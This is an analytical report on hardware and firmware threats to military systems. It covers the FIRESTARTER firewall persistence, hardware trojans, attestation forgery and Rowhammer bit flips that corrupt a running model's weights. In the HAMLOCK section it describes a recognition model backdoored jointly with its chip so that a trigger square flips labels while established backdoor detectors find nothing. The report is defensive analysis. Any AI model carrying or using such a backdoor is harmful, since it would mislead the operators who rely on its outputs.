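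The military effect is disputed. Blinken (2022), in *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine*, said that Russia had aimed to disrupt Ukrainian command and control, and government contracts show that Ukrainian military and police units used KA-SAT. In March 2022, Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, described a "really huge loss in communications". But he later said in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that the armed forces relied mainly on land lines and used satellite links only as a backup, and that coordination had continued.

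Critics replied that land lines do not reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once Russia jammed their radios. Zhora also had an obvious reason to play down the damage. But someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zero Day that the military had too few Viasat terminals for the attack to have a huge effect, and mobile networks stayed up. The attack probably hurt some units badly without disrupting the army as a whole. Its clearest measured effect was in Germany, where operators lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept running.

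The Viasat attack denied service by disabling modems, and the company's engineers knew within hours that something was wrong. An attacker who controlled the same management network might instead have made the modems slow or unreliable, and customers might have tolerated that for weeks. There is no sign that the attackers tried this, presumably because a short but certain effect was more useful to them on the first day of an invasion.

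### FIRESTARTER

Attackers can stay hidden inside a device, as a campaign against firewalls made by the American company Cisco shows. A firewall filters the traffic between networks, so whoever controls it can read, delay or block messages. In 2025 government investigators asked Cisco for help with malware on its older ASA 5500-X models. Cisco (2025) reported that in some cases the attackers had changed the boot firmware, and that the malware survived restarts and software upgrades. *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, classes this malware as a bootkit, meaning malware that runs during start-up.

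Every model on which Cisco found altered boot firmware lacked secure boot. *ED 25-03*, an emergency order that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued to civilian federal agencies that September, noted that secure boot on the newer Firepower models would detect such a change. Cisco was highly confident that upgrading to a corrected release would stop the attackers.

On 23 April 2026 the agency disclosed that the attackers had found another way to stay on Firepower devices. Their malware, FIRESTARTER, gives them remote control and "can survive firmware patching and device reboots" (CISA, 2026). The patches closed the flaws the attackers first used to get in, but attackers who had already planted FIRESTARTER no longer needed those flaws.

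Fixed Intel's *FIRESTARTER Backdoor* (2026) reproduces the full analysis, which describes the case of one civilian federal agency. The attackers probably broke into the agency's firewall in early September 2025 and had installed FIRESTARTER by 25 September. The agency then patched the firewall, but in March 2026 the attackers used FIRESTARTER to return and install more malware. CISA discovered the intrusion because its monitoring picked up suspicious connections from the firewall.

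FIRESTARTER sits in the firewall's base operating system (Cisco, 2026) and did not need to alter the boot firmware. When an administrator orders a restart, the malware saves a copy of itself and adds an entry to the start-up list. Cisco Talos, the company's threat research group, found that it restores the original list and deletes the copy after the restart, so an inspector who later examines the list will find nothing wrong. Secure boot checks only the code and files that its designers included, and the attackers seem to have found a writable file that it did not cover.

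This method fails if the device is unplugged, because FIRESTARTER gets no warning and cannot save itself. CISA considers unplugging the only way to remove the malware's persistence on a device. Cisco prefers a complete reinstallation that includes the base operating system, since a sudden loss of power can corrupt the disk. CISA also told federal agencies not to unplug anything until they had copied the device's memory and received instructions, because unplugging erases the memory, which holds the best evidence of the infection. Ordinary logs are of little use because FIRESTARTER leaves no trace in them.

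CISA analysed a single sample, so the number of victims is unknown. Its order does not apply to systems the Pentagon operates, and the agencies' reports will not show whether any military firewall was infected. Cisco Talos attributes the malware to a state-sponsored group it calls UAT-4356, whose earlier campaign was espionage. None of these sources describes the group slowing or falsifying traffic, although control of a firewall would make both possible.

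### Firmware for Russian drones

In July 2025 unknown hackers attacked the system that supplied Russian units with "1001", a custom firmware for the Chinese company DJI's consumer drones. The firmware makes the drones more resistant to false satellite navigation signals, and by March 2025 it was on almost 200,000 Russian drones, according to SC Media's *Cyberattack compromises Russian war drone firmware developer*.

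*Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*, in The Record, reports that hackers broke into the servers that delivered the firmware, put false messages on operators' terminals and then disabled the system. The account comes from a statement by the firmware's developers, who said that the firmware itself was unharmed. They called the risk of a backdoor "extremely low" but still told operators to disconnect their terminals. According to an analysis from Tufts University, the developers later checked the firmware that units had installed in the week before the attack and found no changes.

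The disruption is well supported, since the developers had little reason to invent a failure in their own product. Their claim that the firmware was clean is weaker, because they were judging their own work and a check that went back one week would miss a change made a month earlier. But nobody has produced evidence that the firmware was changed.

The hackers apparently did not alter any drones, but the attack still did some harm. Units could not convert new drones through the usual system, and operators lost some trust in the drones they already had, which is also a form of degradation.

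### Iran's allegation

On 14 April 2026, Iran's Fars News Agency reported that a "significant" amount of American communications equipment had suddenly stopped working during a US attack on Isfahan Province. It cited field observations and named Cisco, Juniper Networks and Fortinet, according to Arab Times (2026). Fars did not say which attack it meant, though its photograph showed a US aircraft wrecked in a rescue operation earlier that month.

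Tom's Hardware's *Iran claims US exploited networking equipment backdoors during strikes* adds a fourth maker, MikroTik, and reports that devices restarted or dropped offline although Iran had already cut itself off from the global internet. Iranian media saw this as proof of "deep sabotage" and suggested that a backdoor in the firmware had responded to a satellite signal or a preset time. Another theory is that the United States had taken over the devices in advance and linked them into a botnet, a group of machines under one operator's control. Thubron's *Iran claims US botnets or backdoors disabled routers* also describes this theory as unverified. SC Media's *Iran alleges US cyberattacks; China amplifies claims* reports that Chinese state media spread the claims further.

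Iran promised technical evidence but had released none that month, according to Gadget Review's *Iran Claims US Hijacked Enterprise Routers During Airstrikes* (2026), and it does not appear to have published any since. There is no public list of the failed devices, their software versions or their failure times.

The allegation is possible in principle. FIRESTARTER shows that capable attackers plant lasting malware on Cisco equipment, and malware with a timer needs no signal from outside. But the blackout is weaker evidence than Iranian media suggested, because an intruder already inside the country's networks could send commands between Iranian machines, and some outside links remained. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, judged that Iranian state hackers had probably switched to satellite services such as Starlink.

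The equipment could also have failed without any backdoor. Airstrikes cut power and cables, and a network device restarts when its electricity supply dips. Some restarts would have happened anyway. If a province had 10,000 network devices and each restarted once every 100 days, about four would restart in an average hour. An intruder could instead have used a known flaw. In November 2025 Cisco warned of an attack that forced unpatched firewalls to restart, which is one of the symptoms Iran described. Sanctions make it harder for Iranian organisations to get updates and support.

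A secret arrangement between Washington and American manufacturers would not explain the failures of MikroTik devices, because MikroTik is a Latvian company. Intruders who broke into several makes of device would explain failures across several brands, and so would a power cut.

Iran could settle much of this by publishing device logs and electricity supply records. If four makes of router failed in the same second while other equipment on the same supply kept running, a power cut would be unlikely. If Chinese routers in the same rooms failed too, an American backdoor would be unlikely. Investigators would then need to compare firmware and memory copied from failed devices with clean copies of the same versions. The strongest evidence would be code that an independent laboratory could trigger on a spare device to reproduce the failure.

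Finding malicious code in firmware would not establish who put it there. If the code carried the manufacturer's valid signature, that would point to the manufacturer or to someone who had stolen its signing key. Unsigned code would suggest that someone altered the device after it left the factory.

### Signed updates

To sign an update, the manufacturer computes a checksum of it, called a hash, and combines the hash with a private key to produce a signature. The device holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them. It computes the hash of the update it received and installs the update only if the signature is valid for that hash.

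An enemy who breaks into an update server cannot use it to install altered firmware if the private signing key is stored elsewhere. The device also needs a version counter so that it can reject old firmware. Otherwise, the enemy could install a version from three years ago, which still has a valid signature and may have well-known flaws.

### Measured boot and attestation

Secure boot blocks a component with a bad signature, while measured boot records every component that runs, good or bad. Before each program starts the next, it calculates the next program's hash and adds it to a register in a security chip:

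new register = H(old register ‖ H(component))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two numbers end to end. The register starts at zero when the device powers on. Software can update it only with this formula and cannot set it to a chosen value.

A toy example with two-digit numbers shows what happens when someone changes a component. Suppose the boot firmware has the hash 12, the loader 35 and the operating system 48. For each component, the register's new value is the last two digits of (7 × old value + component's hash).

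| Step | Original loader | Altered loader (hash 36) |
|---|---|---|
| After the boot firmware | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 |
| After the loader | 7 × 12 + 35 = 119, so 19 | 7 × 12 + 36 = 120, so 20 |
| After the operating system | 7 × 19 + 48 = 181, so 81 | 7 × 20 + 48 = 188, so 88 |

The final register is 88 instead of 81, although the operating system is the same. The altered loader cannot remove its own hash, because the boot firmware recorded it before the loader ran, but it does control what goes into the register next. In the toy version, it could record 41 for the operating system instead of 48, which would bring the register back to 81 (7 × 20 + 41 = 181). With a real hash function, the best known way to find such a number is to guess among about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

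Attestation lets another computer check the result. For example, a headquarters sends a tablet a random number, and the tablet's security chip signs the register and the random number with a private key that never leaves the chip. The headquarters verifies the signature and compares the register with the reference value that an unaltered tablet would produce. The random number is new each time, so malware cannot resend an earlier valid answer.

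If the values differ, the headquarters can withhold classified data from the tablet and still let it report its position. In a battle this may be better than secure boot, which would leave the soldier with a tablet that won't start.

Measured boot might have exposed FIRESTARTER if the firewall had measured its start-up list, because the list was different during the restart. A check an hour later would have missed the change because the original list was back in place.

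### Where these checks fail

All of these checks depend on keeping the private keys from attackers. In 2023 an extortion group that had broken into the Taiwanese computer maker MSI published keys that the company used to sign firmware. An attacker with such a key can produce malicious firmware that passes the signature check. A stolen key may be impossible to cancel if the matching public key was permanently built into the chip. A manufacturer that turned hostile would already have its own signing keys, so trust in suppliers is a separate problem.

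Code with a valid signature can also be unsafe. The BlackLotus bootkit, which researchers described in 2023, got past secure boot on Windows computers by installing an old loader that Microsoft had signed. The loader had a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in newer versions, but many computers still accepted the old one. The attackers in the Cisco campaign likewise entered through flaws in Cisco's own software.

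A flaw in the boot ROM is worse, because every later check relies on the ROM, which no update can change. In 2018 researchers disclosed such a flaw in NVIDIA's Tegra X1, a chip used in the Nintendo Switch console and in a small computer that NVIDIA sold for running AI on robots and drones. The flaw let anyone who could connect a cable to the device run their own code before the first signature check, and only a new chip could fully fix it.

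Missing reference values are a more ordinary problem. If a server has six components and the army has approved five versions of each, the register has 5⁶ = 15,625 possible correct final values. Devices therefore also send a log of the individual hashes, which the checker can compare with a list of only 30 approved hashes. Someone has to keep that list complete. If 10,000 devices report every day and 1 percent of them run an approved version missing from the list, the staff get 100 false alarms a day and could easily overlook one altered device among them. Only the developers of unofficial firmware, such as that on the Russian drones, can supply its reference values.

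Measured boot also records a program's hash only when the program starts, so it misses later changes to the program in memory. FIRESTARTER inserted its code into the memory of a program that was already running, so the program's file could have had the right hash throughout.

### Attestation for AI accelerators

For years attestation covered a server's main processor but not the accelerators that run the AI. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI accelerators, changed this with its H100 chip, announced in 2022. The H100 and its successors have their own root of trust and a private key for signing reports on their firmware and settings. Customers can check a report against reference values that NVIDIA publishes, using either its online service or their own software. In January 2026 the company announced that its Vera Rubin systems would extend this protection to a whole rack of processors and accelerators.

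A military network without an internet connection cannot use the online service, so its administrators must import the reference values and lists of cancelled keys by hand. Until they do, a properly updated accelerator may fail the check, and one with a cancelled key may pass it. The Army does not appear to have said publicly whether NGC2's servers use such checks.

Physical attacks are the most serious known weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, watched the data passing through and recovered the keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With these keys, they could forge the processor's attestation reports. NVIDIA's protection relies on both the processor and the accelerator being genuine, so the forged reports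 also let them run AI workloads with that protection off while the checks still passed.

The attacker needs to open the server and control its operating system, and Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from the threats their protections cover. In a guarded data centre, the risk comes mainly from insiders and anyone who handles the server before delivery. A drone that lands behind enemy lines is much more exposed, because the enemy can work on it in a laboratory for months. If every drone has its own key, an enemy who extracts one can imitate only the captured drone, and its owner can cancel the key. If the whole fleet shares a key, the enemy can imitate any drone in it.

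An accelerator can pass every attestation check and still give bad answers. The standard attestation report covers firmware and settings, not the model. Operators can add a hash of the model's weights to the measurements, which would reveal later changes to them but not poisoning during training. Attestation also does not reveal a malicious change to the circuit itself, because an altered chip can run the correct firmware.

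## Malicious changes to chips and how inspection finds them

A malicious change to a chip's circuit is called a hardware trojan. Attestation cannot reveal one, so the chip's owner has to test how the chip behaves or take it apart and examine the circuit.

### From specification to finished chip

A chip contains millions or billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Small groups of transistors form logic gates, and each gate performs one simple operation on 0s and 1s. Designers start from a specification of what the chip should do and describe the circuit in code that resembles a computer program. They often buy ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers, from other companies. Design software turns the description into a list of gates and then into a layout, a drawing of every transistor and wire.

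The design company sends the layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The foundry turns the layout into a set of masks, which work like stencils for projecting the pattern onto silicon with light. Another company may package and test the chips before distributors sell them. Few design companies can afford their own foundry. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) cited a forecast that a production line for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion by 2020.

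Each handover gives somebody a chance to change the circuit. *Ten years of hardware Trojans*, a survey written from the attacker's perspective, describes seven scenarios, with attackers ranging from a company's own design team to outside suppliers.

| Stage | Who could make a change | Possible change | Does the finished chip match its layout file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | An employee of the design company | An undocumented function | Yes |
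| Purchased blocks | The block's supplier | Extra gates inside the block | Yes |
| Design software | The software's maker, or an intruder | Gates added while the software creates the layout | Yes |
| Handover to the foundry | Anyone who can alter the file on the way | Added or swapped gates | No |
| Manufacture | A foundry employee, or the foundry itself | Altered masks or altered silicon | No |
| Packaging and distribution | A packaging company or a broker | A different chip under the same label | No |

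The most thorough inspections compare the chip with its layout. If a supplier hides a trojan in a purchased design block, the trojan becomes part of the layout and the foundry reproduces it exactly, so the comparison shows no difference. Reviewers have to find it in the design before the chip is made.

### Trigger and payload

Most hardware trojans have a trigger, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which then does the damage. The payload might stop the chip, leak a secret key or, in an AI accelerator, make some results wrong.

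Manufacturers test chips for defects by feeding them inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. Their software chooses inputs that exercise the gates in the design. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) points out that the software therefore does not try to exercise gates that a foundry has added, because they are not in the design.

A tester is also unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If it is one particular 64-bit number, there are 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. The attacker can make accidental discovery even less likely by requiring several numbers in the right order.

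A more elaborate trigger helps a trojan hide from tests, but it normally needs more gates, which make the trojan easier to see under a microscope and to detect from the chip's power use. Yang and colleagues describe this trade-off, and two well-known demonstrations approached it from opposite directions.

### Changed doping and a one-gate trigger

The trojan that Becker and colleagues designed alters existing transistors and adds no gates. Foundries mix small amounts of other elements into silicon, a step called doping, to control how each part of a transistor conducts. By changing the doping of a few transistors, an attacker can fix a gate's output at 1 whatever its inputs are. The wires and the shapes of the transistors stay the same, so ordinary microscope images show nothing wrong.

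The paper's main example was a random number generator based on Intel's, which produces 128-bit numbers for uses such as encryption keys. The altered version still passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests, but the attacker could choose how many bits of real uncertainty the numbers contained. With 32 bits, an enemy would have only about 4.3 billion keys to try, which would take 72 minutes on a computer that tested a million keys a second. The enemy could then read the messages that feed a battle management system and perhaps forge them.

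A doping trojan can only alter existing gates, so an elaborate trigger is difficult to build. Its effect is usually present all the time, so Yang and colleagues consider it easier to find by testing. The random number generator is an exception, because nobody can tell from a few outputs that they came from a small set.

Yang and colleagues hid an elaborate trigger in as little as one added gate, whereas a conventional trigger that counts events needs hundreds. Their trigger stores a little electric charge each time a chosen wire in the processor switches between 0 and 1. In normal use, the wire switches rarely and the charge leaks away. A program written by the attacker makes the wire switch so often that the charge builds up and sets off the payload, which gives that program the highest level of access.

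The researchers manufactured a processor with this trojan because no design software could simulate the whole attack. The trojan worked on the finished chips, and a varied set of ordinary programs did not trigger it. The attacker must be able to run a program on the victim's machine. Differences in temperature, voltage and manufacture can make the trigger fail or go off by accident, so making it stealthier may make it less reliable.

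The attackers in this scenario receive a finished layout and can add a circuit only where there is empty space, so designers might try to leave them no usable room. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues tested this idea in a contest, described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*. Four teams with 23 designers in total spent an estimated 3,240 hours protecting layouts for a 7-nanometre process, and three attackers spent about 1,080 hours trying to insert trojans. Even the most carefully optimised layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit. However, the organisers had told the attackers which parts of each layout held sensitive data, which a real attacker at a foundry might have to work out from the layout itself.

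### A backdoor divided between model and chip

A trojan in an AI accelerator can also work with a change to the model. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor split between a recognition model and the chip that runs it. The attacker adjusts a few of the model's weights so that one to three of its internal values become unusually large when a trigger, such as a small square, is in the picture. This alone has almost no effect on the label, but a small circuit in the altered chip monitors those values and, when they are large, raises the score of the label the attacker wants.

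Suppose a model running on an ordinary chip gives a launcher with an orange square on its roof a score of 3 for "launcher" and 0 for "lorry", and so labels it a launcher. On the altered chip, the payload adds 6 to the "lorry" score, so the model labels it a lorry.

The tests covered models that recognise handwritten digits, traffic signs and everyday objects. The altered chip raised the share of pictures with a trigger that received the attacker's label from at most 0.6 percent to between 93 and 100 percent. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than three percentage points. Two established methods for identifying backdoored models flagged none of them. One of these methods searches for a small pattern that makes a model give the wrong label, but without the altered chip these models give the right one.

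An army that tests a model on a trusted computer before loading it onto a drone would therefore not find the backdoor. Testing the model and the chip together is better in principle, but the testers would still have to include the trigger in their inputs. Amgain and colleagues also tried two methods that look for suspicious inputs using only the system's responses. Even with the altered chip in place, these methods did little better than guessing.

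The evidence for the hardware part is weaker. The researchers designed a circuit for a 45 nm process but did not manufacture it or run hardware tests to detect it, so their claim that the trojan is undetectable is a prediction. The circuit's size is nearly fixed, so how easy it is to detect depends on the size of the chip. The larger version would take up about 0.004 percent of the area of the biggest accelerator they considered. In the smallest, it would take up 0.1 percent of the area and raise power use by 3.4 percent, which a careful engineer might notice.

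The attacker also has to control both the model's weights and the circuit. The most plausible culprit is a company that makes a custom accelerator and loads the customer's model onto it. The customer could expose the change by reading the weights back and comparing them with the original, but Amgain and colleagues consider this practically impossible on a finished device. They did not study general-purpose processors or the graphics chips that run most large models. Where the attack applies, it is more dependable than one that relies on flipping bits in memory, because the circuit responds the same way every time.

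### Power and timing fingerprints

Every transistor draws a little current when it switches, and extra gates can delay the signals around them. Engineers can record a chip's power use and timing while it performs a fixed set of tasks, then compare the results with those from a chip they know to be clean. The method leaves the chip intact, so they can use it on every chip in a delivery.

According to Becker and colleagues, such methods can typically detect only trojans larger than about a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of the design. In a chip with 10 million gates, that means at least 1,000 to 10,000 gates, while the smallest trigger built by Yang's team needed one. HAMLOCK's circuit would be near the limit in the smallest accelerator and below it in the largest.

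The limit exists because no two chips are exactly alike. Suppose chips of one design draw 10 watts on average and typically differ from each other by 0.2 watts. A trojan that draws 0.001 watts adds only 1/200 of that difference. Measuring one chip repeatedly reduces measurement error, but it doesn't reduce the variation between chips.

A clean reference chip can also be hard to obtain, because if every chip came from the same suspect foundry, all of them may contain the trojan. Simulations of the circuit are often too inaccurate to use instead. One solution is to fingerprint several chips and then take those same chips apart. If inspectors find no trojan, the fingerprints can serve as the reference for the remaining chips.

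Designers can also add circuits that monitor the chip from the inside. But a foundry that inserts a trojan can disable the monitor, as *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) points out.

### Comparing the chip with its layout

Designers build most digital chips from standard cells, which are ready-made layouts of common logic gates from a library for the foundry's process. The cells are in the chip's lowest layer, and inspectors can expose them from the back by milling and etching away the silicon. The inspectors then photograph the layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software joins thousands of these images, aligns them with the layout file and checks whether each cell looks like others of the same type.

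In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues measured how well comparing a chip with its layout files reveals changes. They used four real chips made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, where a smaller number means a newer process with smaller parts. Nobody could add a trojan to a finished chip, so one of the researchers altered the layout files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. The others then searched for the mismatches without knowing where they were. Each chip had a working cell in four places where the file showed only filler, and a different cell from the file's in six others.

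| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms (added + replaced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 + 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 + 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 4 + 11 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 17 + 343 |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms. A person would have to check 554 of the 3.4 million cells, which is manageable. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, so cleaner preparation would reduce their number.

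All three missed changes were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The perfect scores on the other chips are weaker evidence than they seem, because six replacements are a small sample. A method that missed one replacement in four on average would still find all six 18 percent of the time (0.75⁶).

Photographing each chip took between 23 and 53 hours, although the chips were only about one to two square millimetres. A large AI accelerator covers roughly 800 square millimetres, and one microscope working at the rate achieved on the 28 nm chip would need more than three years to photograph it. Faster microscopes, or several working in parallel, would shorten this, but the newest accelerators also have much smaller parts than a 28 nm chip.

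### Cells that look the same and do the opposite

The missed changes might have been due to poor pictures or to cells that really do look alike. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, went back to the same images to find out. For each type of cell they combined up to 50 pictures, which removed most of the noise, and recorded the positions of the vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots. They then scored how similar two types are:

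similarity = vias that line up ÷ all vias in the two cells

If 12 of 16 vias line up, the score is 0.75. Pairs of cells with equal width but different functions averaged 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 in the 28 nm library. The newer cells themselves are therefore more alike, so a better microscope would solve only part of the problem.

The researchers also used via positions to repeat the search for replaced cells. They found all 24, including the three the earlier method had missed. They report fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but their results table shows this for only two. False alarms fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the software mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. Combining both methods might avoid the worst of these errors, since the older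 one worked well on the 65 nm images.

The 2023 team placed its changes at random, but a knowledgeable attacker would choose replacements that look right, so finding all 24 is only limited reassurance. In the 28 nm library, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells with different functions and identical via patterns. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one such pair each, and the 65 nm library had one pair with nearly identical patterns.

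Almost all of these pairs have opposite logic. For example, a buffer passes on the value it receives, while an inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Replacing one with the other inverts the signal without changing the wiring.

To show what such a swap could do, the team altered the layout of a small open-source processor. Two swapped cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the circuit that checks permissions approve every request. Any program could then read protected memory or get around secure boot. They did not manufacture the altered processor. Their trojan also had no trigger, so a test that attempts a forbidden operation would expose it. Adding a trigger would take many more swaps.

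A designer can prevent this problem by instructing the design software to avoid the cells in the indistinguishable pairs. For the 28 nm library, this meant excluding nine cell types, which increased the processor's area by 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. An attacker at the foundry could still insert one of the excluded cells, but the inspection would find it because it would no longer resemble any cell that belongs in the design.

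This protects only chips not yet made, and only against swaps within one library, not against changed doping. Special imaging can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which sits just above the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. The researchers also examined only four libraries, and their prediction that newer processes will be worse is based on a single 28 nm example.

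A more basic limit is that inspectors need the layout file. A design company has it, but an army that buys a commercial processor usually does not. The army can still compare several chips with each other, which would reveal a few substituted chips in a delivery but not a change that every chip shares.

### How many chips to destroy

Inspection from the back destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample and must infer the condition of the rest. X-rays can produce detailed images of an intact chip, but so far this requires a particle accelerator.

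Suppose someone has mixed altered chips into a large lot, so that 1 percent of the chips contain a trojan. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is clean is 0.99, and the chance that n chips are all clean is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one altered chip, the inspectors need

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They must therefore destroy 299 chips. Photographing and analyzing the 28 nm chip in the 2023 study took about 40 hours. At that rate, 299 chips would require 16 months of continuous use of one microscope.

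The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every trojan they examine. If they recognise only half, as with the replaced cells on that chip, they have to destroy 598 chips. Small lots reduce the number only slightly. Even with perfect recognition, inspectors would have to destroy about 258 chips from a lot of 1,000 with ten altered ones, more than a quarter of the delivery. Few weapons programmes could afford that, and the Pentagon uses its levels of assurance partly to decide which custom chips justify such effort.

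If the attacker instead altered the mask, every chip made with it contains the trojan, so inspecting one chip is enough, provided the inspection can detect the change. But a mask for small chips often holds several copies of the design, and the attacker may have altered only some of them, so inspectors should take one chip from each position. If the trojan consists of changed doping or a swap between two identical-looking cells, even destructively inspecting the whole lot would not reveal it.

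Inspecting one chip from each mask is therefore a sensible minimum for an army that has the layout. This checks for changes made at the foundry, where a single change affects the most chips. Cheaper checks on every chip, such as fingerprints, are better for detecting substitution during packaging or transport, because a substitute from another source is likely to differ from the genuine chip by much more than one gate.

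### Have hardware trojans reached real weapons?

There is very little public evidence that adversaries have made malicious changes to chips. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had reported a hardware trojan in practice, and the cases people usually cite all have other explanations.

The strongest case concerns an FPGA, a chip whose circuit the customer configures after buying it. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported finding a backdoor in a military-grade FPGA from Actel, an American company that Microsemi had bought. They had extracted a secret key that unlocked undocumented functions. Microsemi denied building in any way to bypass its customers' security and said the functions were for factory testing. Amgain and colleagues list the discovery as a documented backdoor, while Knechtel and colleagues write only of potential vulnerabilities. The hidden access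 seems to have been real, but nobody has shown that an enemy put it there. If it was a test function that the manufacturer left in place, it would be a serious weakness but not a trojan.

Amgain and colleagues also cite the secure boot module in Cisco equipment. In 2019, researchers showed that they could alter the configuration of an FPGA that the start-up checks relied on. They exploited a design flaw, not something hidden in the chip during manufacture.

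After Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria in September 2007, commentators suggested that a hidden function in imported chips had switched off Syrian radar. Nobody has publicly produced such a chip, and jamming or an intrusion into the air defence network could have had the same effect.

In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server circuit boards made by the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and no one has publicly shown an altered board. The alleged attack added a chip to a board rather than changing a chip's own circuit.

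Counterfeit chips are much better documented than maliciously altered ones. In 2010 US prosecutors charged the chip broker VisionTech with selling fakes, and Becker and colleagues note that many were destined for critical equipment, including radar tracking in F-16 fighters and control systems for ballistic missiles. The motive was money, and nobody has reported finding trojans in them. But the case shows that chips of unknown origin can get into the weapons supply chain, as an attacker's altered chips would have to.

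One explanation for the lack of confirmed cases is that hardware trojans are rare. An attacker has to act years before the chip enters service, and a foundry caught inserting a trojan could lose its customers. Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove rogue engineers could add a circuit without disturbing a tightly scheduled and rigorously checked production process. Attackers also have easier methods. The group behind FIRESTARTER, for example, gained lasting control of firewalls through software alone.

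The other explanation is that trojans exist, but nobody has found them or those who have kept it secret. Few organisations take chips apart to look for them. Amgain and colleagues argue that a failure caused by a trojan would look like a random glitch, so investigators might replace the part and move on. A government that did find a trojan would have good reasons to keep quiet, including the chance to study the attacker. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each trojan in a weapon had a 2 percent chance of becoming public. If there were 20, the chance that none had become public would be 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent.

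In most weapons, chip trojans are more likely to be rare than to be common but unnoticed, because intruders have repeatedly succeeded with easier methods. This is less convincing for the few systems that matter most to an enemy, because a state that had spent years placing a trojan in one of those would probably save it for a war, and there might be nothing to notice until someone activated it.

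## Memory faults that damage a running model

An attacker can also damage a model on a chip that contains no trojan. While the model runs, its weights are held in memory, where a physical fault can change a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. This bit flip alters the running copy but not the file on disk. Attestation covers only what the device loaded, so it does not detect the change.

### How reading memory can change it

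Most computer memory is DRAM, which holds each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells lie in rows, and the computer has to open a whole row to read any part of it. Because the charge leaks away, the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Opening a row makes the rows beside it leak slightly faster. If a program opens one row thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge for its bit to flip. Researchers call this Rowhammer. The program never accesses the neighbouring row, which may hold another user's data.

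Memory makers have added circuits that detect busy rows and refresh their neighbours early, but these circuits can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have learned to overload them. Weak cells also differ from chip to chip, which is a bigger obstacle for the attacker. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three memory modules and found weak cells in 7 percent of the memory pages (small fixed-size blocks) on one and 61 percent on another. An attacker therefore has to test the particular chip first, and capturing one drone doesn't reveal where the weak cells are in the next.

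### What one flip does to a weight

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction F:

value = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, E is 14, or 01110 in binary, and F is 0. Flipping the top bit of the exponent changes E to 11110, or 30, and the weight to 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

| Bit that flips in a weight of 0.5 | New value |
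|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |

Suppose a layer of the model adds up 1,000 products that normally total 3, and the damaged weight multiplies an input of 1. Its product changes from 0.5 to 32,768, which raises the total to about 32,770. If the next layer multiplies that total by a weight of 0.05, it gets about 1,639, while its other products add up to only a few units. Every sum that uses the damaged result depends almost entirely on it, and by the last layer the scores have little to do with the picture. With an input of 2, the damaged weight's product would exceed 65,504, the largest number this format can hold, and the calculation could produce infinity.

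Nearly all weights are smaller than 2, so their top exponent bit is 0 and they can grow in this way. Models that store weights as 8-bit whole numbers are more resistant. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, point out that a flip in such a number always leaves it between −128 and 127, so an attacker usually needs more flips.

### GPUHammer

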